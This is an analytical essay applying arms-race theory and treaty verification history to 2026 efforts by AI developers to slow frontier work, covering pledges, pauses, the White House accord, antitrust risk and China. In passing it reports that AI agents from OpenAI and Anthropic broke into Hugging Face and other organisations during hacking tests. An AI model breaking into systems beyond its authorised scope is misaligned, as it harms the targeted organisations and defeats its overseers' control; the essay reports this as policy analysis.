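*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why countries that only want to be safe may still race. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem called the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade.

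Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built one, the author expected Britain to have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so he recommended building. Jervis notes that the author never mentioned that neither country might build, which biased the comparison towards racing.

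How severe the dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other countries can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look the same** | Most dangerous, since even peaceful states may strike first | Both sides may be able to feel secure, with care |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Safest, since peaceful states need no offensive weapons |

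Many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even a fort can be threatening. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer help them.

Defending one's own cities against nuclear missiles may look like the most aggressive step a country can take, because a country that doesn't fear retaliation could strike first. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) says the Nixon administration also wanted disarmament and a military advantage from the treaty, so the parties to an agreement don't need to share a single purpose.

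*Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a forum post, applies the table to AI developers by replacing attack with work on capability and defence with work on safety. It places developers in the most dangerous cell, where capability has the advantage and outsiders can't easily tell which kind of work a company favours, partly because similar experiments may serve both. If that is right, hiring more safety researchers may do little to reassure a company's rivals.

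But the security dilemma doesn't explain every arms race. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls a later article in which Jervis argued that the dilemma did not cause the Cold War. When two sides want incompatible things, reassurance can't remove the conflict.

### Which arms races can cooperation end?

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares three ways of slowing an arms race: cutting back alone, rewarding the other side's restraint without a formal deal, and negotiating. It examines how well each works when the sides have different preferences and when they are uncertain about each other. Such uncertainty can arise when a government exaggerates its strength, has poor intelligence, misreads what it sees, or fails to control its own armed forces.

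The games described earlier suggest which strategy suits which race. If the race is a stag hunt, one side might end it by cutting back alone, provided the cut convinces the other side that it is safe to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side's restraint has to depend on the other's. None of the three strategies works in a deadlock unless one side's preferences change. Downs and his co-authors leave out chicken because they consider it too unstable to produce a lasting arms race.

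They also show that a purely defensive step may not slow a rival down. Suppose one country's new defences make each enemy weapon 10% less effective. The enemy gets less for its money, which may persuade it to buy fewer weapons, but it also needs more of them to achieve the same result. If it is determined enough to reach its original goal, it will buy more.

Downs and colleagues took their examples from arms races that did not end in war. They reproduce a list by the political scientist Samuel Huntington that includes naval races between Argentina and Chile (1890 to 1902), Japan and the United States (1916 to 1922), and Britain and the United States (1916 to 1930). Each ended in the year of a naval agreement.

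### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain each agreed to keep no more than 525,000 tons of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the most powerful warships. Japan accepted a limit of 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Because a fleet's strength depends on the size of its rivals' fleets, limits in fixed proportions could save a great deal of money without much changing any country's relative strength.

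Japan accepted a smaller navy than the United States, which in return agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Without those fortifications, the United States would find it much harder to attack Japan. Japan's smaller navy, in turn, could not defeat the American one far from Japanese waters. Jervis considers the arrangement one of the most ambitious attempts to strengthen both sides' defences at once.

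The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that it didn't need them because capital ships were huge, took years to build, and usually stood in the open while under construction. Spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty admitted that spies wouldn't notice if a ship was slightly over its permitted weight, but believed they would notice a large excess. A country that discovered a secret battleship would still have had years to respond before it sailed.

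The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so spies could not tell whether a rival was keeping to a limit. Inspectors probably could have, since they had monitored Germany's disarmament after the war and even France admitted that the system had worked. But Britain refused to accept inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing.

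Navies also competed by building ships that the treaty didn't cap. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and it didn't limit destroyers or submarines, so navies built more of all three. At a 1930 conference in London, the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to these classes. Japan asked for 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers and got 60%. A Japanese spokesman said the ten-point shortfall would let the United States attack. Japan's admirals also resented the 70% that their government accepted in lighter ships.

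In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany, not to undetected cheating. They still count the treaty as a partial success because the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, although the powers kept building other weapons.

### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

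Britain's refusal illustrates the problem that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but they may also expose weaknesses the other side could exploit. If no level of inspection is both thorough enough and safe enough, the countries will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

They derive the minimum level of inspection from a model of one country that might cheat. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) the chance that inspectors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs k, success brings a gain of G, and the agreement saves the two countries S in total. The other side can offer at most S as a reward for keeping the agreement. If we leave out discounting, an agreement can deter cheating only if:

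[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because inspectors catch it or because it reveals the finished weapon. The right side is its expected gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5. If secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding each period, inspectors need a 28% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need a 69% chance. If inspections good enough to catch half of all attempts would reveal too much about the country's defences, a deal is possible on the slower weapon, with its 10% chance, but not on the faster one.

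In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The countries could increase inspections until cheating wasn't worthwhile. So fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control is rare.

One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so opening it to inspectors would have revealed how to get past his guards. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

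The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can sometimes verify compliance without exposing military secrets. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the banned missiles were smaller and moved on mobile launchers, so the treaty needed inspectors, unlike the Washington Naval Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. In later talks, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles.

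The Soviet Union also came to accept inspections after its political leaders concluded that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### Counting chips and inspecting training runs

Advanced AI chips have some of the features that made battleships easy to count. Only a few companies make them, and the largest data centres need buildings, cooling systems and power supplies that satellites can photograph. But a company's use of its chips is more like aviation between the wars. The same chips can train a new model or serve customers, and a company can switch between these uses much faster than a factory could switch from airliners to bombers.

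Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that agreements on dual-use technology depend on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. Both problems apply to AI, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely used in both settings.

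| What inspectors check | What it could show | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and data centres | Total computing power | Location and size of facilities, plans for expansion |
| Electricity use and data traffic between chips | Whether many chips are probably training one model | Customer demand, timing of the next release |
| Records of a training run | How much computing it used, and on what | The model's parameters, training data and methods |
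| Interviews with staff | Undeclared projects | Research plans and strategy |

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A company with 100,000 chips could reach the limit in 29 days. If it hid 5,000 chips from the inspectors counting them, those would take about 19 months, which might be slow enough to ignore. But if researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the hidden chips could do it in two months. A limit on chips would therefore need frequent revision. Limits on warship tonnage did not face this problem, because no new idea ever made an extra thousand tons of warship ten times as useful.

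Inspecting the training itself would show more. In a scheme researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model during training. The company would later give its account of the run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the run to check that the results matched the snapshots. But repeating part of a run requires the model's parameters, code and data. These are a company's most valuable secrets, and a government might worry that a rival's army would use them.

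Baker and colleagues describe ways to reduce this exposure in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They conclude that countries could eventually combine six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technical tools still had to be built or tested against determined cheating. The ideal tool would resemble the sensor at the missile factory, reporting only whether a company had broken the limit.

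A neutral inspector could also see everything and report only violations. Coe and Vaynman think this could work in principle, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep spies out, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Rival AI companies in the same country have an easier task than hostile governments because they don't fear that an inspector will help to bomb their data centres, though they do fear losing the methods that keep them ahead.

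### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

Competition law generally prevents companies from agreeing to restrain one another, but a government can restrain all of them at once. American cigarette companies relied heavily on television advertising in the 1960s. In 1969 they offered to give up broadcast advertising together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 2 January 1971.

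According to the Federal Trade Commission, cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. They had been spending about $217 million on television and radio, and they moved roughly half of that to magazines, newspapers, billboards and the like and saved the rest. Smoking per adult did not fall, and it rose slightly over the next two years. One would expect this if the companies had mostly been advertising to take smokers from each other.

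Investors seem to have expected the companies to benefit. The economists Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin reported in 1988 that events leading up to the ban had raised the value of tobacco shares. In 1991 E. Woodrow Eckard found that the companies' market shares became more stable after the ban and that their profit margins rose.

However, the companies may have gained for other reasons. From 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give time to messages against smoking, and most of these messages disappeared with the advertisements. James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had reduced smoking by more than the advertisements had increased it. If so, the companies gained partly because smokers heard less about the danger. Eckard's findings also suggest that the ban weakened competition, which would have let companies charge more. Some of the extra profit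 would then have come from smokers paying higher prices rather than from an end to wasteful advertising.

The saving was also temporary. By 1975 the companies were spending $491 million, about as much as in 1970 after adjusting for inflation. This may be because, in the contest model, a ban that makes everyone's advertising half as effective leaves each company with as much to gain from outspending the others. A limit produces lasting savings only if it also covers the other ways to compete, or if spending more on them does less to put a company ahead. AI companies that agreed to limit the size of training runs could similarly spend more on data, researchers or better methods.

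### The conditions that AI developers lack

Jervis argues that rivals cooperate more easily when being cheated would not ruin them, because they can then wait for clear evidence before responding. Britain could have discovered a secret battleship a year late and still had time to respond. A company whose rival secretly trains a better chatbot can probably recover too, since the leading developers have usually caught up within months. But if the first company to build AGI gained a lasting advantage, a single undetected violation might be decisive. An agreement would therefore be easier to make while companies are still competing for ordinary market share.

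The number of parties matters too. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare models a prisoner's dilemma with three states and finds that the third makes agreement much harder. All three can still rationally pause, most importantly when two of them would gain by pausing together even if the third did not. The five powers at Washington had nearly all of the world's large warships. There are about as few leading AI companies, but followers with open-weight models are only months behind. The leaders would soon need to include these followers in any pact or accept that they would catch up.

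Detecting a violation doesn't help if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American research institute critical of arms control, argues that the US government often overlooks violations to keep negotiations alive, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A grim trigger has this weakness in practice, because the wronged side may not carry out its threat to retaliate. But NIPP's evidence comes from governments that often have other reasons to stay on good terms. A company losing customers to a rival might be quicker to retaliate.

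Even a well-monitored agreement depends on the parties continuing to want it. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that the Biden administration and Russia extended New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, for five years from February 2021. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's exchange of information, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The extension expired in February 2026.

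Political change can also make agreements possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that states often reach them when a new leader or unrest at home makes a rival's behaviour less predictable. States that had relied on an informal understanding sign a lightly monitored agreement as insurance, while those that had expected their rival to deceive them risk an agreement but insist on intrusive inspections.

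## What have AI developers done to slow down together, and what stands in the way?

In 2026 several AI companies slowed part of their work, and the heads of some of them said the whole industry should do the same. No treaty or law required this, so the year was a rough test of whether rivals hold back when one company does.

In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense for a company that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, because pausing alone without a lead would give it the sucker's payoff. However, Anthropic would judge for itself whether its lead was big enough, and rivals could no longer count on it to stop.

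Anthropic held back one model, Mythos, from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI didn't wait, and in April its GPT-5.5 Pro was almost six points ahead of Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so the sucker's payoff may be less bad than it looks in the first table.

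By June Anthropic had made a different pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismisses it as a promise that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. A report summarised by Fudan University supports such conditions, arguing that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making AI much safer. It proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, subject to verification. But if five companies each promise to slow down once the other four have, they could all keep their word and never slow down. To avoid this, one company has to go first, or someone has to set a date for all of them.

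In July an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for preparations for a possible slowdown. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed about when slowing down would be wise and whether to prepare for it at all. The letter may have made the subject easier to discuss, but preparing for a slowdown doesn't require any company to give up a model or a month of training.

### Pauses after accidents

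Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

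In September OpenAI went further and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

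The two rivals' own accidents explain their August pauses better than a decision to match each other's restraint. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Each company therefore had its own fault to fix, and would have had reason to pause even if the other had carried on.

Rivals did not visibly stop when OpenAI did in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's restraint was also brief. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and by mid-November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Customers probably waited about a month longer than planned, so rivals had little time to respond even if they had wanted to.

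### An essay and an accord

On 12 September Amodei published a plan for the whole industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI development. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could do catastrophic damage.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, this means the reward for joint restraint has risen.

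His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

Altman replied that he agreed, and Elon Musk also supported the idea, but President Trump was sceptical, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

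OpenAI's promise to match the commitment on evaluators is the clearest case in 2026 of one company following another. It was also the easiest of the three steps, because a company can let evaluators in and keep racing. Evaluators matter mainly because they can make a later slowdown possible. Fudenberg and Koh found that rivals who can see each other's internal progress can sustain a slowdown that would fail if they kept that progress secret. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both commitments but reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, a difficulty arms inspectors also faced.

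Greater openness can also reveal that a company is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That estimate would not have encouraged a rival to slow down if it was waiting for Anthropic to do so first.

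On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

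Unlike a pledge by a single company, the accord has all six companies take on the same work at about the same time, so none falls behind by complying. But a signatory could meet all these deadlines without delaying the training or release of any model.

### Two statements on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies had to slow down enough to proceed safely. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei promised to wait longer if the work was not good enough by January,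 and denied that any incident had caused the delay, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the lost time. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

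The top score on Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points, so a six-week delay could decide which company is in front. It would make much less difference to the pace of the whole field. If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its speed, the company now needs only three weeks to make the progress that took six weeks a year earlier.

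Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus in October. If investors do reward caution, a company that holds back alone loses less than the models assume.

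Tech Trenches also complains that outsiders can't check the delay, since they never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. It does accept that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could make the delay checkable fairly easily, by confirming the dates without revealing anything about the model.

Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's but announced no new delay. A day later, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, was still asking whether anyone else would slow down, and the first reports named no company that had matched Anthropic's delay. A few days is too soon to judge whether rivals will follow, because a rival would need longer to change its training schedule and might not announce the change.

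Altman and Brockman proposed limits for every company. The industry would agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise that limit as safety methods improve. A company would also have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

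They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. Laboratories would have to agree on the same test text and method before anyone could use the numbers to enforce a limit.

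Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company in a stag hunt would have the same worry. Publishing figures could reassure OpenAI's rivals, but it would not restrain a rival that gains by racing even when it knows OpenAI is holding back. The statement does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

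Anthropic's delay has the same limitation. It might persuade rivals in a stag hunt to delay too, if they believe the delay is real and expect it to last, but it wouldn't persuade rivals in a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei describes one way a cautious company can change its rivals' incentives. Many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the first table, a benefit of 14 for holding back would make it the better choice whatever the rival did. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and recruits may find it easier to demand a published policy than months of delay. Zvi objects that a company has to keep up in the race to have this influence, and that keeping up encourages others to race too.

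### What a law would change

Amodei doesn't expect voluntary steps to bind everyone, so he wants Congress to pass a law. It would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block dangerous ones. Every frontier developer would also have to let evaluators work inside the company.

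He would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. After training a significantly more powerful model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day wait, with exceptions for alignment, safety and security work.

How much time a company loses to such a wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research, because the company can keep using its previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a company that waits 90 days does work in that time that would have taken 75 days with the new model, so it loses 15 days. A 14-day wait loses it a little more than two. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 45 days in a 90-day wait and seven in a 14-day wait.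 The rule would therefore do little while AI helps researchers only modestly, and would slow companies most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people most need time to study the models.

Amodei's last proposal is to control how fast AI capabilities advance. A law could cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He prefers thresholds. A cap on computing is easier to check from outside, but more efficient training methods would weaken it. Thresholds avoid this problem if the tests are good enough to show when a model has crossed one.

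Either rule would change the payoffs in a way that none of the year's voluntary steps did. A company that rushed past a threshold alone could not sell the result, so it would lose the temptation payoff, and one that held back would know that its American rivals had to do the same. In November 2026 the proposals were still in outline, and critics disputed both who should write the rules and whether the companies should be discussing them with one another.

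### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

In the first table, two developers earn 25 each if both rush and 45 each if both hold. If "rush" meant cutting prices and "hold" meant keeping them high, the same numbers would describe a price war, and an agreement to hold would be a cartel. American competition law forbids such agreements because customers pay for the extra profit. Developers that agree to slow down may sincerely fear catastrophe, but their pact could still raise their profits in the same way.

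In September, an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The report appeared on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, which Altman and Musk had by then publicly endorsed.

American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, since rivals may independently behave alike. The events of 2026 don't look much like a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic paused different kinds of work at different times, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models in November. That would not be a complete defence, however, because an agreement can be illegal even if the companies never carry it out.

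Developers could slow down independently, by private agreement, or because a government rule requires it. These options differ greatly in their legal risks and in the consequences for a company that speeds up again.

| | Why a company slows down | Legal risk in the United States | If it speeds up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | It thinks this is best, or hopes that rivals will follow | Low, if each company decides alone | It may break its word to the public, but owes its rivals nothing |
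| Private agreement | It has promised its rivals | High, especially if the agreement covers output, spending or prices | Rivals can retaliate, but courts won't enforce an illegal pact |
| Government rule | The law requires it | Low, if it only obeys the rule | The government can fine it or block its model |

Companies that decide separately whether to slow down are legally safe but have no assurance about what their rivals will do. An agreement gives them more assurance, but the more firmly it binds them, the more it resembles a cartel. The conditional promises that help sustain cooperation in a repeated game are also risky, because a lawyer might present "we will slow down if you do" as an offer to collude.

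Amodei calls some kinds of coordination "legally challenging". He suggests that governments could host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies would need such an exemption. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one.

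Some experts thought existing law was enough, because courts can already weigh a narrow safety standard's effects on competition. One suggested leaving it to a standard-setting organisation. Another preferred regulation in advance to any agreement among the developers, who have shown they lack the right incentives. The most common view was that companies need guidance but no exemption. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without clear limits would be a slippery slope.

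Another expert doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said that racing makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

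The guidance most of the experts prefer could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. A letter would be quicker than an act of Congress and easier to change. But it describes only the department's intentions, so customers could still sue. An exemption could protect companies from private lawsuits as well, which is probably the best argument for one.

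An agreement to spend less on training would eliminate the most waste for the companies, but it would be the hardest to defend because it restricts competition directly. A shared test for dangerous abilities would be easier to defend, especially if an outside body ran it and each company remained free to set its own prices, budgets and release dates. But it would do less to slow the race.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

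If Congress makes the rules, the companies avoid most of the antitrust problem, but critics suspect that the companies will write the rules for their own benefit, which is called regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get the regulation it wanted. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's November essay. He argues that large laboratories can afford many lawyers, so they will shape the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also says that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who could shut AI down, though he has one for aligning AI itself.

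The critics had more to criticize in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News cites a Semafor report that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while AI companies are making their case openly to a public that distrusts them. Ojha notes in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he didn't invent them to protect Anthropic's lead. Amodei also wrote in November that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm. A company that wanted regulation only for its own protection would probably ask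 for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from those lawsuits.

Even a sincere company can propose a rule that keeps out competitors, so the details of a rule are a better guide to its effects than the company's motives. A $20 million audit would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for a newcomer that earns $200 million. Audits therefore favour large companies unless the government pays for them or scales them to the company's size. A wait of 60 to 90 days that applied only to models that advance the frontier would instead disadvantage the leader, since its followers could catch up while it waited.

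### Developers outside the agreement

A rule that applied only to American companies might let developers elsewhere take the lead. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months at most. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too without meaning to, because they partly depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. They can train on the output of American models, copy methods that others have already tested and sometimes obtain stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

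These estimates allow a rough calculation of what would happen if American companies kept training at full speed but released their models later. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers can learn only from released models, which keeps them 6.5 months behind the models on sale, and that their own research would keep them 13.5 months behind the best unreleased model.

| Extra delay before release | China's distance behind the best unreleased model | China's distance behind the best released model |
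|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |

American companies could delay releasing their models by up to seven months without losing any of their commercial lead, and their lead in the laboratory would grow. Each further month of delay would shorten the commercial lead by a month. This calculation is too favourable to the United States, because rivals across the Pacific can learn about a model through spying or the spread of ideas before it goes on sale. Delaying release also doesn't slow the growth of capability, so it would do little to reduce dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

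ChinaTalk is less confident about rules that slow the research itself, such as a limit on computing power. It expects such rules to use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it, because China is short of chips and each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. It concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. Amodei would also keep restrictions on chip exports, which would protect the lead while American companies slowed down.

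The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The Chinese government's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The United States said both sides had accepted the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued the American use of it. The governments planned another exchange by November. An incident channel might keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

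A government can regulate open-weight developers in its own country, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The best open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders waited at a capability threshold for longer than that, an open-weight model might cross it first, perhaps without the safeguards. The leaders could still use a shorter wait to prepare. Amodei expects careful developers' AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, so in the months before an open-weight model catches up, the leaders might be able to use their own AI to repair many of the weaknesses it could exploit.

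### What customers would lose

Slower progress would also harm customers, as alleged in the September lawsuit. They would wait longer for better models, and companies might keep prices higher if they competed less. The voluntary steps of 2026 did little harm of this kind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, after deciding to postpone pretraining, and OpenAI replaced its shelved model within weeks. But Anthropic's delay will affect customers later, when the next generation arrives.

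A longer slowdown could do much more harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the result. Suppose the benefits lose 5% of their value for each year of waiting, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. If developers going at full speed have an 80% chance of getting the benefits safely, a two-year delay must raise that chance to about 89% to be worthwhile, and a six-week delay to about 80.5%. A patient with a fatal disease would want a much larger improvement before agreeing to either delay, while someone who gave more weight to future generations would accept a smaller one.

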